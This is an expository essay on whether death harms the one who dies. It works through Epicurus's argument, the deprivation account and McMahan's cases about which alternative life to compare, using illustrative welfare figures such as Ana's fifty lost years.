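# Whether ending a life is a harm in itself or only through its effects on experience and preferences

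## What is being asked when we ask how bad a death is

The badness of death is a problem in ethics and in the theory of welfare, which studies what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Philosophers ask whether death harms the one who dies, what the harm consists of, and how large it is. The harm thesis is the claim that death is at least sometimes bad for the one who dies. The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) rejected it, arguing that the dead feel nothing. Most recent writers who accept the thesis hold that death is bad because it deprives people of good life they would otherwise have had.

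Some practical decisions depend on how bad a death is. Hilary Greaves (2014), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, gives the example of a government that might know how many deaths a road-safety scheme would prevent and what it would cost, but still needs a value for each death before it can decide whether to build. John Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, adds the person who wonders whether to risk hang-gliding. Knowing only that death is bad doesn't help either of them much. Harm comes in degrees, and Daniel Rubio, in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, compares the word with "tall", since a six-foot basketball guard is very tall in a league of schoolchildren but short in the NBA. It is easy to find something slightly bad that accompanies dying, but people let surgeons cut them open to gain a few more years, so a defender of the harm thesis needs a harm big enough to make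 sense of that choice.

### Dying, death and being dead

The word "death" covers a process, an event and a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) defines dying as the loss of a living thing's capacity to sustain itself through its vital activities. An organism may lose that capacity gradually, so people speak of a process of dying. The event of death completes the loss. Being dead is the condition of having died earlier. "Socrates is dead" means roughly that Socrates died before now, so it can be true even though Socrates no longer exists to be in any state.

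Pain is part of the process of dying. Greaves lists it among the things a death involves but remarks that it is not really part of death's badness, since the same pain would have been just as bad if the patient had recovered. Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, sets it aside for a related reason. Dying may be dreadful at the end of a long life or a short one, so the dreadfulness does not measure what a person loses when life stops early.

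People object to losing the rest of their lives, not to the condition of being dead. Thomas Nagel (1970) observes in *Death* that if being alive is good, Bach had more of that good than Schubert because he lived longer. But Shakespeare has not suffered more of the evil of death than Proust, though he died some three hundred years earlier. Most people also would not think it a misfortune in itself to spend three centuries in a freezer and then wake with their conscious lifespan intact. "Death" will therefore mean an event, the permanent end of a subject's life, which is assumed to end the subject's experience for good.

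That assumption avoids a dispute about what we are. A patient whose cerebrum has died but whose brainstem still works is alive if we are human animals, but already dead if we are minds. An evaluator can usually leave the dispute open, because the end of experience seems to be what matters. Nagel points out that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying at once and falling at once into a coma that ends in death twenty years later.

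### Bad for whom, and wrong by what standard

Greaves lists the ways a death can harm or benefit people. The dead person loses the benefit of living on. The family grieves, the partner loses a relationship, a household may lose an income it had planned around, and neighbours may hide indoors after a murder in the street. But a death also leaves others the food, water and space that the dead person would have used. Greaves argues that, unless the world is underpopulated, the total harm to society from a premature death is probably well below the usual estimates, which count only the loss to the person who dies.

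Estimates can also err in the opposite way, by leaving out the person's own interest in living longer. Until the 1970s, economists mostly valued a life by what the person would have produced, and some subtracted what the person would have consumed. With that subtraction, the death of a retired person who consumes without earning would count as a gain.

Whether a death is bad for the world is a separate question, because a world can be worse without being worse for anybody. In Broome's example, a couple decide against having a child. No one suffers by their decision, since there is no child to miss anything, but the world may still be worse than it would have been, or better, or equally good. We can find out only by comparing the two worlds. Something can also be bad for a person without being bad overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) imagines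 a villain whose good health is good for him, though one might deny that it is a good thing. His death could likewise be bad for him and not a bad thing overall. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that "good for me" made sense only as a way of saying that something I have is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* replies that Moore's argument assumes what he needed to prove, that "good" alone is enough for every judgement of value.

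Whether a killing is wrong is a separate question from how bad the death is for the victim. Someone killed by lightning can suffer a great loss without anyone having done wrong. A killing can also be wrong when the death is good for the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Hilda, who dies at 25 and would otherwise have fared badly for twenty-five years before five tolerable ones. Her early death is good for her on balance, but killing her without her consent would still be seriously wrong. According to Rubio, the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan attributes part of the wrongness of killing to a lack of respect for persons, though he grants that harm also contributes.

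The strictest consequentialists hold that whether an act is right or wrong depends only on whether its consequences are better than those of the alternatives. They assess how bad those consequences are for the world as a whole, and the victim's loss is only one part of that. So even they cannot infer the wrongness of a killing from the harm to the victim alone.

### Bad in itself, or bad because of something else

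Something is intrinsically good if it is good for its own sake, and extrinsically good if it is good because of something else to which it is related. Helping a stranger in need, for example, may be good because it meets the stranger's need, and meeting that need may be good because it brings the stranger pleasure. The explanations eventually reach something that is good for its own sake, and everything earlier in the chain is good because of it. Intrinsic and extrinsic badness work in the same way.

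A thing can be extrinsically bad by causing something bad, as when seeing a stranger break an arm distresses an onlooker. It can also be extrinsically bad by preventing something good, as when an anaesthetic makes someone sleep through a joyful occasion. The same drug is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, even if no pleasure follows.

Nagel asks whether death is "in itself an evil", but he argues that it can be one only because of what it takes away. In the vocabulary just given, that harm is extrinsic. The claim that death is intrinsically bad for someone is stronger. It means that death would be bad for that person even if the lost future had held nothing worth having.

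Whether death is bad intrinsically or only extrinsically affects how its badness should be counted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, things that are good or bad only extrinsically add nothing of their own to the value in the world, because all their value derives from the things to which they are related. Suppose an evaluator counts the good years missing from a life and then deducts something more because death is extrinsically bad. If those missing years are what made it bad, the evaluator has counted one loss twice. A further deduction needs another reason, such as the death being intrinsically bad or causing some damage that the missing years leave out.

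### Three theories of welfare

The good that a death prevents depends on what makes continued life good. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences are good or bad for someone in themselves. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured an experience by its duration and intensity, which makes it natural to add experiences up. This has the odd implication that a soul choosing between eighty rich years as a human and the faint pleasure of an oyster ought to choose the oyster, provided it lives long enough. John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. Robert Nozick attacked hedonism itself by imagining a machine that would supply any experiences its user wanted, undetectably and for life. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them. Hedonists can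 reply that people who care about real activities get more pleasure than people who chase pleasure, so hedonism would lead us to expect the refusal. If hedonism is true, a painless death can deprive its victim only of the experiences that would have followed.

On the preference account, it is good for people to have their desires fulfilled and bad to have them thwarted, whether or not they notice. A mother who wants her child to be happy gets what she wants if the child is happy, even if the child lives far away and she never hears from them again. Economists adopted this approach because pleasures are hard to measure and compare, whereas preferences can be inferred from choices. But it is hard to say which desires count. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning, with a free supply always available. If each fulfilled desire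 adds to welfare, becoming addicted would make a person much better off. Some theorists therefore give priority to desires about how one's life goes as a whole, and some count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. The account matters for death because dying can thwart a person's desires without the person ever noticing.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people for reasons beyond the pleasure they give or the desires they satisfy. One of the longest lists, William Frankena's, opens with life, consciousness and activity. Nagel holds a similar view. He takes perception, desire, activity and thought to be benefits in themselves, so a life can be worth living even if its bad experiences outweigh its good ones. On such a list, death removes a good that a hedonist would not count, though it would still be bad because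 of what it removes. Critics find it élitist to say that something benefits people who neither want nor enjoy it, and some theorists have answered with a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit only people who want or enjoy them.

### Putting outcomes on a scale

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists developed such functions to represent people's preferences. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, proposes using utility theory to analyse which things are better than others. The number then represents how good an outcome is, regardless of what anyone would choose.

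Any numbers in the right order are enough to rank years of life, but adding their scores together also requires settling how far apart the scores should be, a point that Greaves makes about the scales that health economists use. Suppose a good year scores 0.8 and a poor one 0.2, so that four poor years balance one good year. Squaring the scores gives 0.64 and 0.04, which preserves the order, but it now takes sixteen poor years to balance a good one. One must also settle which items to add. If three goods are worth 10, 20 and 30, their sum is 60, but someone who also counts each pair as a good, worth the sum of its two members, reaches 180.

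A utility function may score moments, whole lives or whole histories. The score of a moment measures how well someone is faring then. The score of a life is its lifetime welfare, usually the sum over its moments, though some philosophers think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if the totals are the same. The score of a history covers everything that happens to everyone, including people who exist only in that history. A painless death may leave every moment the victim lives through as good as before, so that it affects only the total for the life. That total doesn't include a mourner's grief or the birth of a replacement, so counting those requires scoring histories.

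### Ana, a newborn and a hen

The standard case from here on is Ana, who dies painlessly in her sleep at 30 without anyone ever learning of it. Had she not died, she would have lived to 80 at 0.8 units of welfare a year, on a scale where 0 marks a year whose good and bad exactly cancel. Because her death is painless and secret, it causes no suffering, grief or fear. The case also stipulates that the food and space she would have used make no difference to anyone. Rubio similarly imagines an epidemic that kills all the people of a remote village, whom no one else misses. Real deaths are almost never like this, but the stipulations isolate what happens to Ana.

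A newborn and a hen die in the same way. The newborn would have lived 80 years at 0.8 units a year, and the hen would have lived 4 more years at 0.2 units a year.

| Who dies | Years not lived | Units a year | Welfare in those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, aged 30 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| A newborn | 80 | 0.8 | 64 |
| A hen | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All these numbers are illustrative. No one has measured the welfare in a hen's year as a quarter of that in a woman's, and putting both on one scale is an assumption. The last column gives the welfare that the missing years would have contained, and people dispute whether that is the size of the harm. Many people would think Ana's death worse than the newborn's, although the newborn's missing years would have held more welfare. Unlike the newborn, Ana had plans and could picture herself at 50.

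To judge how bad a death is, one must decide whether a loss that nobody experiences can count, and if so, which longer life to compare with the one that ended. One must also say when the harm happens, or why it need not happen at any time. The next step is to decide whether to count lost pleasure, thwarted preferences, or both, and whether to add anything for the death itself. One must then decide whether the loss is smaller for a being that cannot foresee its future, and whether a new life can make up for the one that ended. Only then can one write the answers into a utility function and check whether its results are believable.

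## Deciding whether an unexperienced death can harm

Ana's death causes her no pain, and she never learns of it. Epicurus would have concluded that it does her no harm. In his *Letter to Menoeceus* he argues that "death is nothing to us" for two reasons. The first is that everything good and bad lies in sensation, which death ends. The second is that death has not come while we exist, and once it comes we no longer exist.

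### The argument step by step

Epicurus did not spell out every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies the missing ones, and in a slightly shortened form the argument runs as follows:

1. Only pleasant experiences are good for people in themselves, and only unpleasant experiences are bad for them in themselves.
2. A person's death is not an experience.
3. So a person's death is not intrinsically good or bad for them.
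4. Something is extrinsically good or bad for people only if it causes them to have something intrinsically good or bad.
5. A person's death does not cause them to have any experiences.
6. So a person's death is not extrinsically good or bad for them.
7. Whatever is good or bad for people is so either intrinsically or extrinsically.
8. So a person's death is neither good nor bad for them.

Step 2 is compatible with people being awake while they die. Noticing a death does not make the death an experience, just as seeing a cup does not make the cup an experience. The argument does not cover painful dying, because the pain is itself a bad experience. It applies in full to people who, like Ana, sleep through the end of their lives.

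Few people dispute steps 2 and 7, and step 5 follows from the assumption that death ends experience for good. That leaves steps 1 and 4 open to dispute. Anyone who holds the preference account rejects step 1, because on that account a thwarted desire is bad even for someone who never finds out about it. Hedonists have to accept step 1, so they can say that Ana's death harms her only if they reject step 4.

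### Harm by prevention

The anaesthetic described earlier is a counterexample to step 4. It is good for the surgical patient, and bad for a guest who sleeps through a joyful occasion, only because of what it prevents.

Hedonists can accept all of this, because the pain and the joy that the drug prevents are both experiences. Wareham, in *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death*, makes the same point with a vaccination, which benefits someone by preventing a painful disease. He prefers this reply to an attack on hedonism, partly because hedonism would be hard to refute and partly because the reply works whichever theory of welfare is true.

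Hedonism seems to support the harm thesis. The philosopher Bernard Williams compared someone who dies before life's rewards arrive with someone who enjoys them into old age. He argued that if those rewards are good, more of them must be better than less, so it matters whether someone dies early or late. Voorhoeve (2018) explains in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death* that many critics have therefore thought Epicurus reasoned badly. If only pleasure and pain matter, and both stop at death, then death is not bad in itself, but it could still be worse than living on. An Epicurean needs a further claim to show that it is not.

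### Does the victim have to experience the harm?

Epicurus's two reasons suggest two different requirements. The experience requirement is that nothing is bad for people unless they experience it, or at least could. The existence requirement is that nothing is bad for people unless they exist when it occurs. Frugé, in *Epicureanism and Skepticism about Practical Reason*, points out that the experience requirement implies the existence requirement, since only someone who exists can experience anything. The implication does not run the other way, because someone in a dreamless sleep exists without experiencing anything. A philosopher could therefore drop the experience requirement and keep the existence requirement.

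Nagel's case of secret betrayal tests the experience requirement. In Cyr's version, from *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, your closest friends spread lies about you to everyone you know, but so carefully that you never find out and never notice anyone treating you differently. Most people think the betrayal is still bad for you. Epicureans can deny this, but Cyr finds the denial implausible because they would also have to deny that it is bad for you when someone secretly violates your privacy.

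Unlike the anaesthetic, which deprives the guest of some pleasure, the lies in the betrayal case don't deprive you of any. A strict hedonist will therefore say that the betrayal did you no harm, and anyone who disagrees has a reason to reject hedonism. This makes the case less useful than the anaesthetic for persuading an Epicurean, who begins from hedonism.

Epicureans can also reply without calling the betrayal harmless. You could have found out about it, whereas Ana can never find out that she is dead. In *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, Rosenbaum (1986) bases his defence of Epicurus on this difference. He argues that a state of affairs is bad for people only if they can experience it at some time, and that they can experience it only if it begins before they die. Being dead does not begin before death, so he concludes that nobody can experience it and that it is not bad for anyone.

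Rosenbaum uses "experience" broadly. A person experiences something only if it can affect them, but they need not be aware of the effect, as when someone unknowingly receives a low dose of radiation. He supports the requirement with two examples. A dreadful performance of a Mozart symphony cannot be bad for someone who has always been deaf, assuming that only the sound is dreadful. Nor can the stench of a cheap cigar be bad for someone born without a sense of smell. He thinks this is because neither person can experience the sound or smell.

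These examples involve bad things that a person never experiences, whereas deprivation means missing good things. The deaf person misses the splendid performances as well as the dreadful ones. If music is one of life's pleasures, deafness deprives them of a good deal, even if they have no idea what they are missing. So the examples give us little reason to think that missing a good is harmless when the person cannot tell.

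Rosenbaum's conclusion also concerns only the condition of being dead. He says it does not rule out a person's dying, or even the event of death, being bad for them. He chose being dead because he believes it is what people fear, and he doubts that a momentary event would worry anyone much. But most people who accept the harm thesis object to the event, not the condition. Suppose a blood clot kills Ana. It acts on her while she is still alive, which seems to be enough for "experience" in his broad sense. If so, his requirement gives us no reason to deny that the clot was bad for her.

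He still has to explain why so many people dread being dead if it is not bad for them. He observes that someone who dreads a root canal faces two bad experiences, the dread and the pain, but someone who dreads being dead faces only the dread. He suggests that people may confuse being dead with dying, or may half believe in an afterlife that could turn out to be awful. He also borrows an idea from Lucretius, the Roman poet who followed Epicurus, that we find it hard to think of ourselves apart from our bodies, which might be why people bury the dead in comfortable boxes. These suggestions might explain a fear of the grave, but they do not explain why a person who expects nothing after death would still mind losing fifty good years.

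Opponents of Epicurus have tried to find a case in which the victim cannot discover the harm. The philosopher John Martin Fischer adds a man called White to the story of the betrayal. Your false friends employ White to watch you and stop anyone who tries to tell you the truth. You now cannot find out, but the betrayal seems just as bad for you as before. An Epicurean can answer that you still have a mind that could take in the news White keeps from you, while a dead person does not.

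Nagel's other case is more like death. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, and a carer meets his few remaining wishes. Most people would call this a terrible misfortune for him, although he does not mind his condition and nobody thinks a contented infant is unfortunate. Hedonists can agree if his old life would have been more enjoyable. But if he now enjoys himself just as much, they have to say he has lost nothing.

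Nagel doubts whether the intelligent adult still exists after the injury. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies that the case is persuasive partly because the damaged person is still there and seems to be the same man. If he is the same man, the case is evidence only against the experience requirement. If he is not, the case also counts against the existence requirement, but it is then so much like a death that an Epicurean can treat it as one and deny that the injury harmed him.

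### Does the victim have to exist?

A case in which the victim certainly no longer exists is a clearer test of the existence requirement. According to one story, Virgil asked his friends to burn the *Aeneid* when he died. Nussbaum later conceded that burning it might have been bad for him, because it would have changed the significance of his life's work. Hedonists cannot count the burning as a harm, since it would neither have caused Virgil pain nor deprived him of pleasure. Wareham accepts that hedonism rules out such harms to the dead and considers this a shortcoming of the theory. Convinced Epicureans will reject the example too. Cyr thinks the two sides have reached a stalemate in which neither can persuade the other with more examples.

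Frugé makes more progress by distinguishing two versions of the existence requirement. On the weak version, whatever is intrinsically good or bad for a person must occur while they exist. This is very hard to deny, but it is compatible with the claim that Ana's death harms her, which doesn't require anything bad to happen to her at 45. All her joys and pains fall within her thirty years, and her death is extrinsically bad for her because those thirty years contain less welfare than eighty would have. To rule out this kind of harm, Epicureans need the strong version, on which nothing that occurs when a person does not exist can be even extrinsically good or bad for them.

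One might defend the strong version by comparing death with ordinary losses. Rosenbaum says that when creditors take over a business, the owner still exists to be without it, but a person who dies no longer exists to be without a life. He therefore thinks that calling death a loss does nothing to show that it is bad. He is right about the word "loss", but the deprivation account does not depend on it. On that account, a death is bad to the extent that a longer life would have held more welfare, which requires only that Ana would have had a better life if she had lived longer.

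### Denying that a longer life would be better

Voorhoeve accepts the deprivation account, on which a death is bad for people whenever a longer life would have been better for them. He defends Epicurus by arguing that a longer life would not be better for an Epicurean sage, someone who has learned to live as Epicurus advised.

Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its limit when a person has no bodily pain or mental distress. Rival ancient philosophers jeered that this was the condition of a dead man. Voorhoeve replies that a tranquil person enjoys a great deal. Someone who feels safe can become absorbed in a piece of cheese or a talk with a friend, and take pride in having reached this state by clear thinking.

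To become tranquil, people have to stop wanting things they are unlikely to get, and in the ancient world a long life was one of them. Voorhoeve cites estimates that fewer than half the population lived to 20, and that a 20-year-old had an 8 per cent chance of dying within five years. The sage therefore wants to be tranquil tomorrow only if still alive then, which philosophers call a conditional desire. Death cannot thwart this desire, because it does not include a desire to stay alive.

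The argument also needs a premise about welfare. Voorhoeve proposes that, for a reasonable and well-informed adult, missing something is bad only if it thwarts a desire. Death would thwart none of the sage's desires, so the sage's life is already complete, and more tranquil years would not improve it.

This view differs from Bentham's hedonism. On it, every extra day of tranquillity is pleasant and pleasure is always good, yet the extra day does not make the sage's life better. Someone who accepts this cannot calculate the sage's lifetime welfare by adding up good days. Many people will find the premise about desires hard to believe, because it seems possible to miss out on a good thing that one never wanted. For example, someone who has trained themselves to want very little might be missing out on a lot.

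Even if the premise is true, it implies only that death does not harm sages. Voorhoeve allows that death can be bad for people who would have become tranquil if they had lived longer, and he quotes the Epicurean Philodemus, who thought some of the young die miserably for this reason. This version of Epicureanism is compatible with the harm thesis, which is only about some deaths.

### Less good, but not bad

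A hedonist could also admit that a longer life would have been better for Ana and still deny that her death was bad for her. Suppose a man spends a happy life as a carpenter and never learns that he would have been slightly happier as a baker. It would be odd to say that becoming a carpenter was bad for him. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone decides to give you their winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. You would have been far richer without the stroke, but it is not obvious that the stroke harmed you.

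Escaping pain seems to be good for us even if it brings no pleasure, as when a painkiller relieves a headache. If that is right, but missing a pleasure is bad for us only if we feel the lack of it, then Ana's death is good for her, because it spares her the headaches and disappointments that fifty more years would have brought. The same would be true of almost everyone who dies.

That is very hard to believe, and the example of the guest who sleeps through the joyful occasion is a reason to reject the premise about missed pleasures. But this disagreement matters less than it seems for constructing a utility function. People who hold this view still agree that Ana would have been better off living to 80, so they would give her longer life the higher number, whether or not they would call her death "bad".

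### Reasons to stay alive and to save lives

If death is nothing to us, we seem to have no reason to avoid it. The philosopher Eric Olson argues that an Epicurean view worth taking seriously would imply that nobody ever has a self-interested reason to postpone death. Wareham notes that if Epicurus is right, killing does not directly harm the victim. A rescuer could still act to prevent pain or spare the family grief, but Ana's death involves neither.

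Epicureans can answer that good things are good for us on the condition that we exist. A pleasant evening is good for those who are alive to enjoy it, but that gives nobody a reason to stay alive. Frugé thinks this answer considerably weakens Olson's objection. He therefore asks how our other decisions would change if value were conditional in this way.

He imagines a hiker who drives seventeen hours to the start of the Appalachian Trail and dies of a stroke on arrival. Without the stroke, the hiker would have enjoyed nearly the whole walk and then died of an infected blister. Epicureans who want to say that the stroke deprived the hiker of nothing valuable have to deny that the walk would have had any value relative to the life the hiker actually led. But the walk does have value relative to the longer life, in which it takes place. So the longer life is better than the shorter one only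 if the hiker lives it.

This would make it impossible for Ana to plan. Suppose that at 29 she can have a check-up that would prevent her death at 30. If she has it, she lives to 80, and the extra years are worth 40 units to her. If she stays at home, she dies at 30, and relative to that life the extra years are worth nothing, so she loses nothing by staying at home. The value of the check-up depends on whether she has it, so she cannot use that value to decide.

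The problem also affects decisions outside medicine. Frugé describes practical reasoning as weighing the value of each possible life by its probability. An option with a 20 per cent chance of a life worth 100 and an 80 per cent chance of one worth 70 has an expected value of 76. We would instead choose an option with a 30 per cent chance of 90 and a 70 per cent chance of 80, because its expected value is 83. But almost any choice, even of what to eat, can change the length of our lives in ways we cannot foresee. If years beyond the actual date of death have no value, the values we use in these calculations will nearly always be wrong.

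Epicureans could be more consistent by saying that only what actually happens has value. Frugé tests this with someone choosing between shepherd's pie, lasagne and quiche. On this view, only the dinner the person will cook can have value if the future is already fixed, and none of them can if it is still open. Either way, it is a mistake to think of all three as possible goods, as people ordinarily do when they choose. Since we judge theories of value by the same kind of reasoning, Frugé concludes that Epicureans who accept this view undermine their own grounds for believing it.

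Even if the cook only needs to know that each dinner would be good if it were on the table, that is still a judgement about dinners that may never exist. The Epicurean has just denied that such dinners have any value. Epicureans who allow this judgement about dinners need a reason to forbid it about years of life.

Some philosophers have looked for a middle position. Hershenov proposes that more life can be good for us although death cannot be bad, and Taylor proposes that death can be a harm for a person without being a harm to them. Hershenov's proposal would give a rescuer a reason to save Ana, because she would gain fifty good years. But if those years would have been good for her, her life is worse without them, which is all the deprivation account claims. Frugé argues that anyone who denies this comparison faces the same problem about practical reasoning.

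Voorhoeve avoids that objection because he accepts the comparison. The philosopher Steven Luper had charged that Epicureans cannot allow themselves any motivation to live. Voorhoeve thinks they have a strong one until they become tranquil, and afterwards they can welcome another day without needing it. He admits that this tranquillity requires large sacrifices. Sages must avoid caring deeply for anyone who is likely to come to harm and committing themselves to projects that may well fail. They also cannot have loved ones whose happiness depends heavily on the sage being alive. This defence could apply to Ana only if she had given up her plans for her life at 50, or stopped minding whether she lived to carry them out.

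## Comparing the life that ended with the life it would have been

Anyone who accepts that Ana would have been better off living to 80 can go on to ask how much better. Defenders of the deprivation account answer with a subtraction:

*harm of a death = lifetime welfare if the death had not occurred − actual lifetime welfare*

Suppose Ana's first thirty years also contained 0.8 units of welfare a year. Her actual life then contained 24 units, and a life to 80 would have contained 64, so her death harmed her by 40 units. The thirty years she lived appear in both totals and cancel out, so calculating the harm does not require knowing how good they were. They would matter only if the value of a life depended on how its welfare was spread over time as well as on the total.

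The answer can also be negative. If each of Ana's remaining fifty years would have been worth −0.2 units, a life to 80 would have contained only 14 units. Subtracting her actual 24 leaves −10, so dying at 30 benefited her by 10 units. A few bad years at the end of a long life are not enough to make the answer negative. If she would have had forty-five more years at 0.8 and then five at −0.4, those fifty years would have added 34 units, so dying at 30 harmed her by 34 units. Dying at 75, however, would have been 2 units better for her than dying at 80.

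The same formula applies to events other than death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as one application of comparativism, the view that an event is bad for people to the extent that it makes their lifetime welfare lower than it would otherwise have been. Having a cavity filled, for example, hurts but is good for a patient whose untreated tooth would have ached for months.

### How philosophers arrived at the formula

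Nagel argued in 1970 that death is bad because of what it takes away, but he gave no formula for measuring the loss. He thought that Keats, who died in his twenties, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82, because Keats missed many years that Tolstoy had. But he was not convinced that Tolstoy's loss was small. Human beings cannot live much longer than a hundred years, but to the person living it, a life seems to have an open-ended future, and on that view any death takes away possible goods without a definite limit.

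In *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), McMahan compares a death with what would in fact have happened without it. The person would have lived on for a limited time and then died of something else. McMahan objects to using merely imaginable futures as the comparison. We can imagine miserable futures for someone who has died as easily as endless happy ones, so they give us no more reason to call the death bad than to call it good. And if every death meant the loss of an endless happy future, it would be hard to explain why dying at 30 is usually worse than dying at 80.

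The philosopher Fred Feldman argued in 1991 that the comparison should be between whole lives. Wareham explains that this avoids Harry Silverstein's earlier objection that nobody can compare a period of living with a period of being dead, because a dead person has no level of welfare, not even zero. Feldman compares the value of the person's actual life with that of the life they would have had. If a man's life was worth 70 and would have been worth 100 had he not died, he lost 30 by dying.

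Draper's *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death* (1999) quotes Feldman's example of a flight to Europe. A life that ends in a crash on the way would be worth +500 to Feldman, and a life in which he lands safely and later enjoys his retirement would be worth +1100, so the crash has a value of −600. In 2007, Ben Bradley stated the same calculation for events in general, subtracting the value of the life without the event from the value of the actual life. Calculated this way, Ana's death has a value of −40, which means a harm of 40.

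### The evil of death as the value of life

Broome thinks there is less to explain about the evil of death than philosophers have supposed. He argues that whatever we say using "good" we could say using "better than". We can't treat width the same way, because saying that an electron has no width means more than that nothing is narrower. But "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means only that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. Similarly, calling Ana's life good at 30 generally means that it is better for her to go on living than to die then.

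When we call Ana's death bad, we make the same comparison in reverse, which is why Broome identifies the evil of death with the value of life. Her death is bad for her because she loses the 40 units that would have made living on good for her.

Nagel wondered whether it is terrible to die at 82. Broome replies that dying at 82 is worse than dying later and better than dying sooner, and that no significant question remains after that. The question of how bad a death was is incomplete unless it names an alternative. Ana's death at 30, for example, was 40 units worse than dying at 80 and 8 units worse than dying at 40, but 8 units better than dying at 20.

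Broome concludes that we can learn nothing about the value of living by looking for the correct standard of comparison. The search only clarifies what people mean when they call a death terrible, and he names McMahan as someone who pursued it at length. Broome is right that the standard doesn't affect how we rank possible lives. But an evaluator who wants to know how much someone lost through a particular illness or accident still has to work out which longer life the person would otherwise have had.

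### Deaths that would soon have followed anyway

McMahan illustrates the difficulty with the case of Mort, who dies of cancer at 30. The immediate cause is a haemorrhage. If we imagine only that the haemorrhage had not happened, the cancer would still have killed Mort within days, and if those days would have been agony, he was better off without them. If we imagine that he never had cancer, he lost decades of life.

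In another case, a bus kills two pedestrians, Joe, who is twenty-nine and a half, and Schmoe, who is thirty. An autopsy reveals that Joe had a symptomless disease that would have killed him within two months. McMahan also describes a young cavalry officer in the charge of the Light Brigade. A soldier named Ivan shoots him, but if Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed him a few seconds later.

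McMahan gives no welfare figures, but we can supply some by giving each man 0.8 units a year and a normal lifespan of 80, making the officer 30, and ignoring Mort's pain. The harm then depends on what we imagine away:

| Who dies | What we imagine away | Further life | Harm in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmoe | The bus accident | 50 years | 40 |
| Joe | The bus accident | 2 months | 0.13 |
| Mort | The haemorrhage | 10 days | 0.02 |
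| Mort | The cancer | 50 years | 40 |
| The officer | Ivan's shot | 5 seconds | 0.0000001 |
| The officer | The war | 50 years | 40 |

The small figures come from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's standard theory of statements about what would have happened. On this theory, we consider the possible world most like the actual one except that the death does not occur. For the officer, that may be a world in which Ivan's bullet grazes him and Boris then kills him. Wareham notes that the same problem arises with ordinary accidents. If a bus kills a healthy woman of twenty, the most similar world may be one in which she dies of her injuries a few seconds later.

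A small figure seems right for Joe. A bystander who knew about the disease and could pull only one of the men out of the way should save Schmoe, other things being equal, because Schmoe has more to lose. But it is absurd to say the officer lost only five seconds.

### McMahan's repair

McMahan's solution is to evaluate a death by imagining the world without its transitive cause, which he defines as the complete chain of causes running back from the immediate one. We also remove anything that could not have happened without that chain. We otherwise keep the world as similar as possible up to the time of death, hold the laws of causation fixed, and see how the person fares. If several futures were possible, we weight the goods in each by their probability.

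The causal chain that led to the officer's death includes the Crimean War. Without the war, Boris would not have been a threat either, so the officer lost about fifty years. Without the chain that led to Mort's death, he would never have had cancer, so he lost fifty years too. The chain that led to Joe's death includes the bus accident but not the disease, so he still lost only two months.

This repair depends on a distinction between causes and mere conditions. Ivan could not have fired if he had never been born or had no oxygen to breathe, but McMahan has to leave such conditions out of the causal chain, or removing the chain would mean removing most of the world. He doesn't analyze the distinction and admits that it may depend on context. The definition also doesn't limit how far back the chain goes, since it includes whatever caused the war, and whatever caused that. The further back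 we go, the less the officer's alternative life will resemble the one he had.

Joe's mother is unlikely to take comfort from the autopsy. If the disease had killed him two months later, everyone would have called it a tragedy, so she may wonder how dying even sooner can be a small loss. Joe would have had two more months without the bus accident, but no more time without the disease, because the bus would still have killed him on the same day. The two losses, counted separately, add up to only two months. If he had escaped both causes, he would have had the fifty and a half years, worth 40.4 units, that she is mourning. McMahan concludes that Joe suffered a great misfortune, but that we cannot attribute it to his death alone. The misfortune is that the bus killed him when the disease would soon have done so anyway.

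One could say something similar about Gerry, who dies of a heart attack at the limit of human old age. His death takes little from him because something else would soon have killed him, but ageing, disease and death together deprive him of a longer future. McMahan accepts that this is a misfortune we all suffer. We pity Joe more because, unlike Gerry, he has not had a full life.

McMahan separates the harm of a death from how unfortunate a person is overall by imagining two old men, Faust and Fred, whose lives have been about equally long and good. Faust drinks an elixir that gives him the body of an eighteen-year-old, and soon afterwards a bus kills them both. Faust's death is far worse than Fred's, because Faust would have had a second youth. But neither has got more out of life, so McMahan thinks they are equally unfortunate overall.

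McMahan's last case is Genette, a young woman who dies of a genetic condition. Without the condition she would have been a different person, so we can't compare her life with a longer one that she would have had. He sketches three replies without choosing between them. We could accept that her death was no misfortune because she had the longest life she could have had. We could compare her life with that of a very similar woman who lacks the condition. Or we could imagine that the condition had no effect on her, even if that breaks a causal law.

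### Choosing the alternative for a purpose

According to Bergström (2014), Feldman dealt with the officer's case by describing what happened as his dying young rather than his being shot by Ivan. In the nearest world where the officer does not die young, he is perhaps wounded but recovers and lives a long and happy life. But Joe died young too, so this description would also give him about fifty years.

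Wareham accepts that both answers can be right, because they address different questions. A particular death may deprive someone of a week of life, while dying prematurely deprives them of decades. If we ask how bad it is that a person must die at all, we might even compare their life with an immortal one. Wareham thinks that once the event is clearly described, only one evaluation is correct. But he allows more than one description, so people who disagreed about which alternative life to use for comparison can now disagree about which description to use.

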